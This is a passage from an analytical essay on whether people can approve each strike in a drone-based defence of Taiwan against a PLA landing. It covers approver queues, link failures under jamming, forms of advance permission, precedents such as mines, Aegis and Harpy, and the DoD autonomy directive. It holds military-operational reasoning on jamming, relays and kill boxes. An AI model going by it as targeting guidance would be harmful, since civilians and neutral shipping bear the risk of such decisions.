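| The whole area | 1 | One order | One order | One order |

Requiring one approval per target ship instead of one per weapon cuts approvals per hour by a factor of 40 for drones and 14.5 for mixed raids. Stretching the battle from 1.4 hours to a day cuts them by a factor of 17. Taiwan can also control the unit of approval more easily than the length of the battle, since the PLA decides how long its ships stay in the outer layer.

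If each approval took two minutes, approving 2,800 weapons an hour would keep about 93 people fully occupied. Mixed raids would need 34 people, and approving each ship once would need three. At 20 seconds per approval, the three cases would need 16, six and one. A raid would presumably take longer to approve than a ship. If checking a raid's course and the shipping along it took 15 minutes, two people could approve seven raids an hour.

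The figure of 70 an hour assumes that each approval stays in force until the ship is out of action, however many weapons that takes. It also assumes that the approver can tell ships apart, which the CNAS plan advises Taiwan not to count on at this distance.

The time available could be shorter than 1.4 hours. The Wall Street Journal recently outlined the plan, which SETN's *無人機居核心 華爾街日報揭台灣「地獄景象」防禦構想阻共軍登陸* summarises in Chinese. Under this plan, Taiwan would watch the fleet with long-range reconnaissance drones as it nears the middle of the strait. The attack would begin only when the ships come within 24 nautical miles (44 km) of Taiwan, and waves of attack drones would follow at 12 nautical miles. A ship at 15 knots covers the distance between those two points in 48 minutes. Disabling 100 ships in that time would take 5,000 approvals an hour for drones alone, about 1,800 for mixed raids,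 or 125 if each approval covered a ship. At two minutes per approval, approving by ship would still need only five people.

### Twenty craft in ten minutes

Firing ten weapons at each of twenty landing craft makes 200 engagements. If each weapon needs its own approval, the defenders at one beach must give 20 approvals a minute for ten minutes. At 30 seconds per approval, that fully occupies ten approvers. If one approval covers a craft and everything fired at it, the rate falls to two a minute, which fully occupies one approver.

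Approving every weapon takes more people when more drones are needed for each craft. If most drones miss and 20 are needed per craft, the work fully occupies 20 people. If the drones steer themselves over the last stretch and four are needed, it occupies four.

### Waiting for an approver

Ten approvers could keep up only if each new request came in just as one of them finished the previous one. In practice requests would bunch up, and a team with no spare time could never clear the backlog.

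Engineers estimate such delays with a standard queue model, which call centres use to decide how many people should answer the phones. It assumes that requests arrive at random and go to the first free person, and that some take longer than others. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, applies it to AI software that must ask a person before it takes certain actions, such as placing a large purchase order. The model gives the average wait:

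*Average wait = chance that a request has to wait ÷ (requests the team can handle per minute − requests arriving per minute)*

Twelve approvers who each take 30 seconds per request can handle 24 requests a minute, four more than arrive. The model gives a 45% chance that a request has to wait. Dividing 0.45 by the spare capacity of four requests a minute gives an average wait of 0.11 minutes, or about seven seconds. The table gives the calculated results for other team sizes.

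| Approvers | Share of time busy | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | Nearly all, eventually | Keeps growing |
| 11 | 91% | 68% | 20 seconds |
| 12 | 83% | 45% | 7 seconds |
| 15 | 67% | 10% | Under 1 second |

So two extra people remove most of the delay, but only if all 12 approvers share one queue. If each had a separate queue and requests went to them at random, the long-run average wait would be 150 seconds, because some approvers would be idle while others had several requests waiting. A ten-minute wave would end before the average wait grew that long, but it would still be much longer than with a shared queue.

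But the PLA sends its landing craft in timed waves rather than at random, so 20 might come out of the haze together. Ten approvers who each take 30 seconds per craft can approve strikes on ten craft in the first half minute and on the other ten in the second. In that minute the last craft get about 460 m closer to the beach, which is tolerable in a run of 5 km.

Approving every weapon is much harder if all the requests come at once. The same ten people would need ten minutes to give 200 approvals, and by then the craft would be less than 400 m from the beach. Giving all 200 within a minute would take 100 approvers. The queue model's 12 approvers are therefore too few if the defenders want to fire most of their drones at the start of the run.

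Besanson also wants the software to treat a request as refused if nobody answers in time. That is sensible for a purchase order, which someone can place again the next day, but on a beach a default refusal lets the landing craft through. A commander would be tempted to reverse the rule and let the weapon attack unless somebody objects. But Besanson points out that a check that gives way whenever people are busy has no effect when the load is highest.

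### What adds to the load

People must also judge decoys and neutral ships, which adds decisions that never lead to approvals. Before the landing craft launch, the middle case has 180 PLA vessels, 120 decoys and 20 neutral ships. Judging all 320 objects in 1.4 hours means about 220 decisions an hour, three times the 70 approvals an hour needed for 100 ships. At two minutes each, the work would take eight people instead of three.

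Repeat attacks require more approvals if each approval covers only one salvo instead of lasting until the ship is disabled. If a salvo has an even chance of disabling a ship, each disabled ship takes two approvals on average, which doubles the rate to about 140 an hour. Somebody also has to judge between salvoes whether the ship is still working, which may be harder than identifying it in the first place.

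If landings on six beaches took place at once and each weapon needed an approval, the defence would need 120 approvals a minute near the shore. Giving each beach its own team of 12 would take 72 approvers. A single pool of 63 could achieve about the same average wait with nine fewer people, but it would need working links to all six beaches. The saving is small because the approvers at each beach already share a queue, which provides most of the benefit.

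Air defence would also need decisions at the same time. Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate at least 100 Chinese fighter sorties every two hours, which would add at least 50 decisions an hour if each sortie needed one. That is a small number, but people would have to decide faster. A jet at an assumed 900 km/h covers 5 km in 20 seconds, the whole time allowed here for a nominal approval. The same people probably couldn't do both jobs, so air defence would need its own approvers.

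### What reduces it

Taiwan could not launch enough weapons to reach the highest rates. The published orders and production goals for its two main types of long-range attack drone add up to about 1,850, less than half of the 4,000 in the drones-only case. Firing 4,000 from trucks that hold 12 each would take 334 trucks. The mixed raids would need about 480 Harpoons, and Taiwan has bought 400. The rate of 2,800 approvals an hour shows how the formula works, but Taiwan could not reach it with the drones it has ordered or planned so far.

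Approving each weapon separately is also less work than the rate suggests, because most weapons go to ships that the approver has already examined. Suppose the first approval for a ship takes two minutes and each later one takes five seconds, just long enough to check that the ship is still worth hitting. A ship that takes 14.5 weapons then needs about three minutes of attention, and four people, rather than 34, could keep up with the mixed raids. The later approvals would still let a person hold back weapons once a ship was disabled.

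The defenders may also have more than ten minutes to strike the landing craft. Pettyjohn and Campbell note that RAND's 2009 study gave the craft an hour to unload, four times the 15 minutes assumed earlier. If the defenders spread their 200 weapons over the ten-minute run and that hour, the rate falls from 20 a minute to about three, and two approvers can cope. But the infantry would be off the craft within the first few minutes, so the extra time would help stop only vehicles, supplies and the craft's next trip.

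Software could also reduce the load by sending people only the doubtful cases. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a system that refers a case to a person when it cannot narrow the possibilities to one answer. If it referred 30% of the 320 objects in the outer layer, an assumed share, three people could review them at two minutes each. When reviewers run short, the system allows a higher error rate so that it refers fewer cases, which in the strait would mean more mistakes during the heaviest attacks. A good decoy would never be referred, because the software would misclassify it with high confidence. People would also no longer approve every strike, since the software would decide the other 70% of cases alone.

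### Letting the pilots approve

Near the beach, letting drone pilots approve their own strikes could save the most staff. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating aircraft operations, reports that militaries usually assign at least one operator to each uncrewed aircraft. Assuming an FPV sortie takes three minutes including preparation, 200 sorties in ten minutes need 60 pilots. Each pilot already has to choose what to hit. If the pilots can also approve strikes, there are 60 approvers for work that would fully occupy ten.

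When pilots can approve their own strikes, a person approves every weapon and no queue forms. Approvers run short when pilots have to ask an officer at headquarters for permission. Giving pilots the authority would require pre-delegation, but only to people who look at each target before they attack it.

The arrangement depends on having many pilots, and automation is meant to reduce their number. A common measure of how many machines one person can manage is called *fan-out*:

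*Drones per operator = average time between moments when a drone needs attention ÷ time each moment takes*

*FleetScape* (2026), a study of people supervising inspection drones, reports that each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Taking manual control took about 38 seconds, planning a new route about 51, and checking a drone before take-off only five. At those rates, one operator could supervise between nine and 12 drones. With ten drones each, six operators could manage the 60 drones in the air at one time, but approving every weapon would still take at least ten people. Automating the flying would therefore create a new shortage of approvers at the beach.

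Attack drones would need attention at different times from inspection drones, so the exact figures won't apply to them. There is also evidence that very large groups overload people. *GURU* describes field studies for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one person supervised 100 robots, but the measured workload repeatedly exceeded the overload threshold.

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on offensive swarms, points out that an operator spends less time on each robot when a single command goes to several. This reduces the workload, as a larger unit of approval does. But the drones then have to divide the targets among themselves, and Taiwan has only begun to test this. TechRadar's *Hivemind AI takes command of drone boats* reported the first coordinated swarming test on the water there in August 2026. The boats identified and escorted a vessel on a surveillance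 mission, and none had to choose a ship to attack.

### Whether there are too many decisions for people

The argument that volume rules out human approval is strongest when a small headquarters has to approve every weapon. In mixed raids, that means a thousand approvals an hour. Probasco reports that army leaders hope to reach that many decisions an hour, but no published exercise or operation shows a staff doing it. The first day of the American campaign against Iran averaged 42 targets an hour, and many of those were probably approved beforehand.

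The argument is much weaker when each approval covers a ship. Seventy approvals an hour is still more than the Iranian average, but three people can give that many if each approval takes two minutes. The high case, with 800 infantry boats and 120 landing craft, is still manageable. If all 920 crossed the last 5 km in the same 11 minutes, it would take 43 people to look at each one for 30 seconds, or seven or eight people at each of six beaches.

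The speed of the targets is a better reason than the number of approvals to doubt that people can keep up. A hovercraft at 60 knots covers the last 5 km to the beach in 2.7 minutes. If a person starts considering a strike when it is 5 km out and takes two minutes to approve it, the hovercraft will be about 1.3 km from the beach, leaving a weapon about 40 seconds to reach it. Adding approvers would not speed up each decision. Watching from higher ground, or deciding in advance that any hovercraft heading for the beach is a lawful target, would help more.

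### Whether more approvers would be enough

The number of people needed is not an obstacle on its own. The table gives an estimate of how many approvers six beaches would need if each approval takes 30 seconds and the average wait is at most seven seconds. The allowance for losses and the second watch are assumptions, and the other figures come from the queue model.

| | One approval per weapon | One approval per craft |
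|---|---|---|
| Approvers at each beach | 12 | 3 |
| Six beaches | 72 | 18 |
| With enough spares to lose a third | 108 | 27 |
| Two watches, so that people can rest | 216 | 54 |

Even 216 people is only about the size of a large army company. Three approvers per beach may be too few if a whole wave appears at once, since they would need three and a half minutes to look at 20 craft, compared with one minute for ten approvers.

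The team needs spare approvers because it would be under bombardment. A team of 12 that loses two people has no spare capacity, and its backlog starts to grow. If all 12 worked in one bunker, a single missile could stop approvals for the whole beach. Spreading them out makes them harder to kill but more dependent on radios and cables, which the PLA would try to jam or cut.

Approvers also have to avoid choosing the same craft. If 20 pilots each pick one of 20 craft at random, about seven craft will have no drone coming at them, while others will have two or more. The simplest remedy is to give each team its own stretch of water. That prevents most of the duplication without communication between teams, but it splits the shared queue, so one team may be overwhelmed while the next has nothing to do. Teams can keep a shared queue only if everyone has an up-to-date picture of which craft are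 already taken, so the benefit of adding approvers depends partly on the network that connects them.

Keeping that picture accurate takes time too. Suppose each approval takes 30 seconds for someone working alone, plus one second for every colleague whose choices they have to check. Keeping up with 20 approvals a minute then takes at least 15 people instead of ten. At two seconds per colleague, it takes 28. At three seconds, no number is enough, because the extra checking takes up all the time each new person adds. These times are illustrative, but they show that a team can grow too large for more people to help much. Several small teams with clear boundaries would probably do better than one big team, even if some people were idle at times.

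More staff would also give each person fewer decisions, which should improve their judgement. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) reports an experiment that measured how accurately people classified objects at loads of six, nine, 12 and 15. The researchers expected busier people to skip steps or leave objects unclassified, so they designed software that adjusted the number of cases it sent each person to the load. Taiwan could collect similar figures in exercises and use them, rather than an assumed 30 seconds, to set the size of its teams.

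The exercises would need to test whether reviewers catch mistakes, as well as how fast they decide. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which deals with software that needs human sign-off, recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they reject a proposal, and inserting harmless but wrong proposals to see whether anyone notices. A Taiwanese drill could similarly include a fishing boat or a disabled transport among the proposed targets. A team that approved it in 20 seconds would be fast enough for the strait, but adding more people who reviewed targets the same way would increase the number of bad approvals an hour.

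Taiwan is still in the early stages of this training. AsiaOne's *Taiwan holds first joint drill using multiple attack drones in modernisation push* (2026) reported that in September the armed forces held their first joint exercise with several types of attack drone. Pettyjohn and Campbell found that drone instruction concentrated on basic operation of small aircraft, and that Taiwan had trouble retaining professional soldiers. According to SETN, Pettyjohn thinks six years of funding should be enough to build the drone industry and make a Hellscape usable in combat, but expects that training the troops and reorganising the forces will remain difficult.

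## What happens to approval when communications are jammed

An approver who has enough time may still be unable to approve a strike, because a picture of the target has to reach the approver and then the order has to reach the weapon.

A photograph of the target is harder to send over a jammed link than an order to attack. Suppose a usable photograph takes 100 kilobytes, an order takes 100 bytes, and jamming has slowed the link to 1,000 bits a second. The order arrives in under a second, but the photograph takes 13 minutes, during which a ship at 15 knots moves 6 km. An approver on a bad link may therefore be able to permit an attack without seeing what the weapon is about to hit.

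### Why links fail

The radio waves that carry video travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth eventually blocks them. Their reach depends on the height of the antennas:

*Range in km = 4.1 × (√height of one antenna in metres + √height of the other)*

A shore antenna on a 30 m building has a range of 27 km to a drone boat with a 1 m mast and 51 km to an attack drone flying at 50 m. The outer layer lies 40 to 80 km from shore. To reach a boat 80 km out, the antenna would have to be about 340 m up, on a mountain or an aircraft.

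Satellites can relay signals beyond the horizon, but these links can fail too. Semenchenko and colleagues describe the autumn 2022 first mission of the MAGURA V3, a Ukrainian drone boat. The five boats lost their connection to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. None reached the target, and only two came back. Later versions carried a second satellite antenna. The company that runs the satellites can also cut the link. SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February 2026. In *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, the Institute for the Study of War found that this was already making it harder for Russia to hit Ukrainian supply lines at longer ranges.

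Jamming works by drowning the signal in noise. What matters is which transmitter is stronger at the receiver, and both weaken with the square of distance:

*Jamming ÷ signal at the drone = (jammer's power ÷ pilot's power) × (distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)²*

A drone gets closer to the jammer as it approaches the target, so the link carrying the pilot's commands is most likely to break near the end of the flight. The video may last longer because its receiver is on shore, further from the jammer. The pilot could then watch the last seconds of an attack without being able to stop it.

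Ordinary signal delay is a smaller problem than jamming. A signal takes about half a second to travel from a drone to its operator and back through a high-orbit satellite. An FPV drone at 150 km/h covers 20 m in that time, which makes it hard to steer, but a ship moves only 4 m, so the delay hardly affects an approval.

### Far from shore

The CNAS plan allows for the loss of these links in the outer layer, where its weapons attack any ship they meet. Pettyjohn and Campbell think small underwater drones could still report the time and the fleet's position and direction in a short burst that would probably survive jamming. Radio barely passes through seawater, so a drone would have to surface or raise an antenna to send it. If the drone reported every half hour, a ship could move 14 km between reports. The reports would be accurate enough to aim a raid at the fleet, but not for an approver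 to choose a ship.

Some of Taiwan's weapons need a communications link to find a target. Semenchenko and colleagues report that the Kuai Chi, the drone boat Taiwan plans to buy in the largest numbers, relies on a separate aerial drone to detect ships. The more expensive Endeavor Manta has its own radar and recognition software. If jamming cuts the link between a Kuai Chi and its spotter, the boat cannot work as intended, even if a person has approved the attack.

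*The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, argues for fully autonomous weapons on the grounds that communications would be impossible. It also lists faster-than-human decisions as a benefit. But its timeline ends in December 2024, and it estimates that the weapons are at least five years from being ready.

That seems to contradict Pettyjohn and Campbell, who think fairly simple weapons would do. But the two plans leave different amounts of judgement to the weapon. The Belfer Center wants software that can apply the laws of war and the rules of engagement by itself, while a CNAS drone only has to find a ship inside an area a person has already approved. Simple weapons could therefore be ready sooner, but people would have to make the difficult judgements before launch, with less information.

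### Near the beach

Within 5 km of shore the horizon does not block radio signals, but an approval may still depend on two links, one between the drone and its pilot and another between the pilot and the approver. If each link works 70% of the time, independently of the other, both are up 49% of the time. Letting pilots approve their own strikes removes the second link and the queue for approval.

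Pettyjohn and Campbell expect the PLA's large jamming aircraft to be out of range here, leaving small jammers on the landing craft. That may be too optimistic. Semenchenko and colleagues put the reach of the jammers on a Type 054A frigate, a common Chinese escort, at about 40 km. A frigate escorting the big ships in the middle layer would be within 40 km of the beach, though its jamming would be much weaker there than near the ship.

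The table shows when an FPV drone would stop receiving commands on a 5 km flight from the beach to a landing craft carrying a jammer. The values are calculated by assuming that the link fails when the jamming is as strong as the signal, that the craft is 25 m long and side-on, and that the drone's wide-angle camera produces a picture 640 pixels across.

| Jammer's power compared with the pilot's radio | Distance left to fly | Time left at 150 km/h | Length of the craft on screen |
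|---|---|---|---|
| A hundredth | 0.5 km | 11 seconds | 20 pixels |
| A tenth | 1.2 km | 29 seconds | 8 pixels |
| Equal | 2.5 km | 60 seconds | 4 pixels |
| Ten times | 3.8 km | 91 seconds | 2 pixels |

Radios that hop between frequencies would keep working longer, but a stronger jammer still forces the pilot to choose a target earlier, when it is smaller on the screen. The pilot could probably tell a landing craft from a fishing boat at 20 pixels, but at two pixels would be locking on to a dot, if the software could lock on at all. A zoom camera or a spotter with a telescope would help, although the spotter would have to tell the pilot which of 20 dots to hit.

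### Whether choosing the target is enough

With pixel lock, a person chooses the target craft and the drone finishes the attack alone. Nobody can call off the attack once the link is lost, but this is also true of many older weapons. Pettyjohn and Campbell recommend a version of the Hellfire missile that needs no guidance from its crew after launch, and few people would say that such a missile chooses its own target.

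The drone is slower, so more can change before it hits. In the 60 seconds of the equal-power case, the landing craft moves about 460 m. Its crew might surrender, or a rescue boat might come alongside, but neither is likely in the minute when the craft is heading for a defended beach.

More likely, the drone will lose its target in spray or behind another craft. If it then dives into the sea, the person has approved a strike only on the chosen craft, but if it searches for something similar, the person has in effect approved a strike on any similar target within a small area.

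Choosing a target before the link fails can be full human approval, but only if the person who chose it had the authority and could see what the target was, and the drone attacks nothing else.

### Ways to keep a person connected

Engineers have several ways of getting a picture back, an order out, or both. They differ in how much information they can carry.

| Method | What it can carry | Where it fails |
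|---|---|---|
| Relay drone or balloon | Live video and orders beyond the horizon | It must stay up and keep transmitting, so the PLA can find it |
| Satellite link | Live video and orders at any distance | Jamming, or a provider that cuts off service |
| Network of drones | Positions and labels, perhaps a few pictures | Too few drones survive, or none can reach the shore |
| Fibre-optic cable | Full video and orders | The cable runs out, snags or breaks |
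| Burst message | Time, position and heading | No live picture, and soon out of date |
| Pre-programmed mission | Nothing after launch | Nobody can change or cancel it |

Relays are the simplest way to extend a radio link past the horizon. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* notes that an ordinary FPV frame can carry relay equipment instead of explosives. A relay 1,000 m up could reach a drone boat more than 130 km away. Pettyjohn and Campbell suggest a drone 18 km up and 200 km east of Taiwan for a view of the whole strait. The island's air defences would lie between the drone and the fleet.

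A network of drones could operate without relying on a single vulnerable relay. In *Operating Low-Cost, Reusable Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Contested Environments*, Hamilton and Ochmanek (2020) proposed a "targeting mesh" for the US Air Force. Many cheap drones would watch the same area and share what they saw, so the mesh could still locate targets even if a large share of the observations failed. They argued that outside disruption should not affect the mesh because it was designed as a closed system that needs nothing from outside.

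The mesh is good for finding ships, but it doesn't help an approver on shore, who is outside the closed system. Connecting the approver would require the link to shore that the design avoids.

But it might need only one such link. If each of 50 drones has a 5% chance of reaching the shore, and the chances are independent, at least one gets through 92% of the time. A list of 100 ships, with 100 bytes for each, would take 80 seconds to send at 1,000 bits a second. An approver could then mark the ships to attack and let the mesh divide up the weapons. In practice, a strong jammer would affect many of the drones at once, so the chances would not be independent. The approver would also be trusting the drones' labels without seeing the ships.

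Since the RAND proposal, drone networks have moved into combat. ISW reports that Russia has used mesh networks to support long-range drone communications since late 2025. These networks carry messages between a drone and its operator, a simpler job than finding targets and dividing them among the drones. Taiwan's August 2026 test of coordinated drone boats was closer to the RAND idea, but the boats did not have to choose targets.

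A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies. Video and commands travel through the cable, so the pilot stays fully connected under jamming. However, the Kyiv Independent reports that the price of a 50 km spool has risen from around $300 to around $2,500, while a radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. Russia and Ukraine both import most of their cable from China, so Taiwan would need another supplier and a stockpile. Drones used in the last 5 km would need much shorter spools, which makes fibre far more practical there than in the outer layer.

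Ukraine has also launched fibre-optic drones from its Sea Baby boats. Semenchenko and colleagues list attacks on the ports of Tuapse and Novorossiysk in September 2025. The boat carries the small drone most of the way, so the cable can be short. But the pilot on shore still needs a radio or satellite link to the boat.

If every link fails, the weapon can follow a route set before launch. Ukrainian boats do this with inertial navigation, which estimates position from the boat's own movements. Assuming an error of 2% of the distance travelled, a drone would be 1.6 km off course after 80 km. A ship could move 12 km during the same flight, so the drone would have to search for it even with perfect navigation.

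### Jamming and machine guidance in Ukraine

A weapon that needs no pilot can still be jammed if it navigates by satellite. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, citing research by the Royal United Services Institute, reports that the hit rate of GMLRS, an American guided rocket, fell from nearly 70% in 2022 to often about 8% in 2025. Jamming was a significant cause, along with better Russian air defences. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* describes a similar effect on Russia's long-range attack drones around late 2024. Removing the link to a human operator would therefore not protect Taiwan's weapons from jamming unless they could also navigate without GPS.

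Ukraine has responded to the jamming of small drones mainly with control by cable and terminal guidance. The Belfer Center reports that drones became less effective from late summer 2024, as jamming and other defences improved. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that the Ukrainian military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, up from 0.5%. Trench Art, a defence newsletter, reports that FPV drones were the first to get AI guidance on a large scale, in 2025, and that longer-range drones followed in 2026.

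The longer-range drones matter more for the outer layer. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, describes drones with a range of 30 to 200 km that partly guide themselves to the target and resist jamming much better than earlier models. Analysts counted 130 strikes by such drones on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026. These strikes, about four a day, are evidence that the guidance works in combat, but not that it could handle a hundred ships in an afternoon.

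Pilots give mixed accounts of AI guidance. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* cites one who told Reuters that he had hit what appeared to be a tank about 20 km away and could not have reached it without AI guidance. Another told Euromaidan Press that the technology was "still raw" and performed badly against moving targets, such as a vehicle on uneven ground. A landing craft stands out better against open water, but it also moves and pitches in the waves.

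In most of these cases, the machine takes over the steering, but the pilot still chooses the target. ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes the same arrangement for Russia's Tyuvik attack drone, which completes the strike after an operator picks the target.

The PLA could also put jammers on drones flying ahead of a landing wave, which would cut the pilots' links earlier than jammers on the landing craft would. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* reports that some Russian attack drones now carry jammers to cut the links of the interceptors chasing them, with mixed early results.

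### Too many targets or too few links

A commander could let weapons attack without individual approval because there are too many targets for people to judge or because there is no working link. The table separates these two problems for an attack in the outer layer that lasts 1.4 hours. "Few" means five ships, "many" means 100, and each approval takes two minutes.

| | Good links | Bad links |
|---|---|---|
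| **Few targets** | One person can approve all five in ten minutes. There is no need for autonomy. | One person has plenty of time but no picture. The lost link drives autonomy. |
| **Many targets** | Three people can approve by ship, or 34 by weapon in mixed raids. Volume drives autonomy only if Taiwan cannot supply the people. | Extra approvers have nothing to look at. The lost link drives autonomy. |

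The CNAS plan for the outer layer belongs in the bottom right cell, where there are many targets and the links are lost. The lost links rule out individual approval there, because without them an approver could not see even five ships, while with them a few approvers could handle all 100.

The number of strikes needing approval matters most at the beach, where communications links are better. Adding approvers or letting each approval cover more strikes would handle most of that load.

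The war in Ukraine supports the view that the problem is the communications link rather than a shortage of people to choose targets. The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukraine's drone use in 2025 at more than 200,000 a month on average, or about 280 an hour. Most of the drones Ukraine builds are FPV models, which are designed to be flown by a pilot. Its heavy use of fibre-optic drones is stronger evidence, because a cable protects the link from jamming but still requires one pilot for each drone.

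The comparison is imperfect because Ukraine's drones are spread along a very long front. Two hundred drones in ten minutes at one beach is a rate of 1,200 an hour.

At that density, the number of drones can itself disrupt their links. The earlier estimate had 60 FPV drones in the air at once. If each video feed takes up 20 megahertz, a typical figure for simple analogue video, 60 feeds need 1,200 megahertz, probably more than the pilots' equipment can use. Some drones would then have to share channels and would interfere with each other even without PLA jamming. Taiwan could control some of the drones by cable, or launch fewer at a time, which would give the landing craft longer to reach the beach.

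## Ways of authorising engagements in advance, and what the rules allow

A jammer cannot block permission that an officer gave before launch. The CNAS plan relies on this throughout the outer layer, and navies have relied on it since they began laying mines. The permission can range from an attack on one known ship to an attack on any vessel.

### Five forms of advance permission

The table lists permissions roughly from narrowest to broadest. Taiwan does not appear to have published rules that assign these decisions, so the ranks and timings are assumptions.

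| Permission | Who gives it, and when | What that person knows | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack one named ship | An approver, minutes or hours before the attack | Which ship it is, why it is a lawful target and roughly where it is | A message to the units looking for it; after launch, only over a working link |
| Attack a located group in one raid | The raid's commander, just before launch | The group's position, course and speed, up to half an hour old when the drones arrive | Hold the launch; after launch, only over a working link |
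| Attack one class of ship in a marked area for a set time | A senior commander, an hour or more before | The usual traffic in the area and what the weapon can recognise | A message, or wait for the time to run out |
| Attack any vessel in a marked area | The president or defence minister, around the time the fleet sails | That the fleet is coming and that merchant ships have had a warning | A message; otherwise the weapons stop when their fuel or batteries do |
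| Junior commanders may approve attacks if headquarters is lost | The president or chief of the general staff, before the war | Nothing about the targets, which the junior commander will see later | Restore contact |

A time limit is the only form of revocation that still works under jamming, because the weapon carries its own clock. The right limit depends on how long the commander's information stays true. Suppose the commander has confirmed that a kill box contains no neutral ships. A merchant ship at 15 knots can cover 12 km while an attack drone flies 80 km, so the commander also needs to know that the water within 12 km of the box is clear. If the permission lasts the 1.4 hours the fleet needs to cross the outer layer, that distance grows to 39 km. For a full day it is about 670 km, nearly four times the width of the strait. Nobody could check that much sea, so a day-long kill box depends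 on warnings to keep merchant ships away.

Passing authority to junior commanders is a different kind of permission, because a person may still look at every target. The best-known precedent is from the late 1950s, when President Eisenhower authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or means to reach him.

A lieutenant on a beach cannot easily tell a destroyed headquarters from a jammed one. Suppose the link has a 70% chance of working in any ten-minute period, independently of earlier periods, and each of 20 posts may act alone after half an hour of silence. In any half hour, there is a 42% chance that at least one post hears nothing and takes over while headquarters is still running. Requiring an hour of silence cuts the chance to about 1.5%, but the fleet can cross the whole middle layer in 1.3 hours. It would be simpler to give the beach commanders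 their authority at the start.

### Mines, missiles and air defences

Anyone who lays a mine authorises in advance the sinking of whatever sets it off. The states that signed the 1907 Hague Convention on contact mines accepted this but set limits. An unmoored mine had to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it lost control of it, and a torpedo had to become harmless if it missed. The states also agreed to warn shipping about minefields as soon as military needs allowed.

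The convention does not cover drones, but some attack drones could search for longer than the one hour it sets as a limit. Pettyjohn and Campbell want attack drones with a range of at least 300 km, partly so that they have time to search. At 180 km/h, a drone with a 300 km range could fly 80 km and then search for another 73 minutes.

Anti-ship missiles have chosen their own targets, in a limited sense, since the Soviet Union introduced the radar-guided Styx around 1960. A crew firing the later American Harpoon normally enters a ship's range and bearing, and the missile's radar seeker switches on near the expected position. If the crew knows only the bearing, the seeker can switch on early and the missile can attack the first ship it finds. Either way, the search is short because the missile is fast. Over 80 km, the target can move about 2.6 km before a Harpoon arrives, and 12 km before a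 slow attack drone does. If the ship could have turned in any direction, the drone has to search an area about 23 times as large as the Harpoon does.

The US Navy faced the same problem with an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk, which could fly more than 400 km and then search in a pattern. It took about 27 minutes to fly 400 km, as long as the attack drone takes to fly 80 km. The navy withdrew that version in the 1990s without having fired it in combat.

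Aegis, the air-defence system on American destroyers, and Patriot, the ground-based system that Taiwan also owns, both have automatic modes. *Army of None* (2018), by Paul Scharre of CNAS, describes how an Aegis crew writes rules in advance, based on factors such as an object's speed, height and direction. In its most automatic mode, the system fires at any object that meets those rules, and the crew can stop it with a switch. Patriot can also engage incoming missiles unless its operators intervene, but Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

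These modes are the usual precedent for letting machines fire when people are too slow, but they differ from a kill box in two ways. The crew sits beside the system, so jamming cannot stop them from vetoing an engagement. Speed and course also identify a missile more reliably than a ship, because very few harmless things fly straight at a warship at twice the speed of sound, while many harmless ships travel at 15 knots.

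A closer precedent is the Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s that searches for enemy radars and dives into them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* suggests that the Harpy already met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. The first version of Taiwan's Chien Hsiang works the same way, so Taiwan has built a weapon that picks its own targets. However, a military radar signal is much better evidence of a lawful target than the outline of a hull.

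A Hellscape is new mainly in its scale. Navies fired searching missiles a few at a time, while a defence relying on attack drones alone would need thousands, each searching for up to an hour or more. Machine classification is only partly new, since some mines in the Second World War counted ships or reacted to their magnetism or sound. A commander could find out what would set off such a mine, but nobody can list everything that image-recognition software will classify as a landing ship. The simple radar seekers that Pettyjohn and Campbell prefer for use over open water are closer to those mines, because they are easy to understand and almost unable to tell one ship from another.

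### What the American directive requires

The most detailed public policy on such weapons is the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each engagement. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguity when it reissued the directive.

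The rules define an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular flotilla counts as a specific target group, but a type of ship does not.

Applying those definitions to the CNAS plan would probably give the following results. The directive binds only American forces, so this comparison has no legal effect on Taiwan.

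| Weapon | Likely category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sea mine | Outside the directive | It excludes mines |
| FPV drone steered by cable all the way | Probably outside the directive | It excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand |
| FPV drone with pixel lock | Semi-autonomous | The pilot selects the target |
| Raid on a located flotilla | Semi-autonomous | The flotilla is a specific target group, if the seekers are likely to find nothing else |
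| Drone or drone boat in a kill box | Autonomous | "Any ship" and "any landing ship" are not specific groups |
| Loitering anti-aircraft missile | Autonomous | It looks for any aircraft in its sector |
| Underwater drone waiting on the seabed | Unclear | It waits like a mine but may travel to its target |

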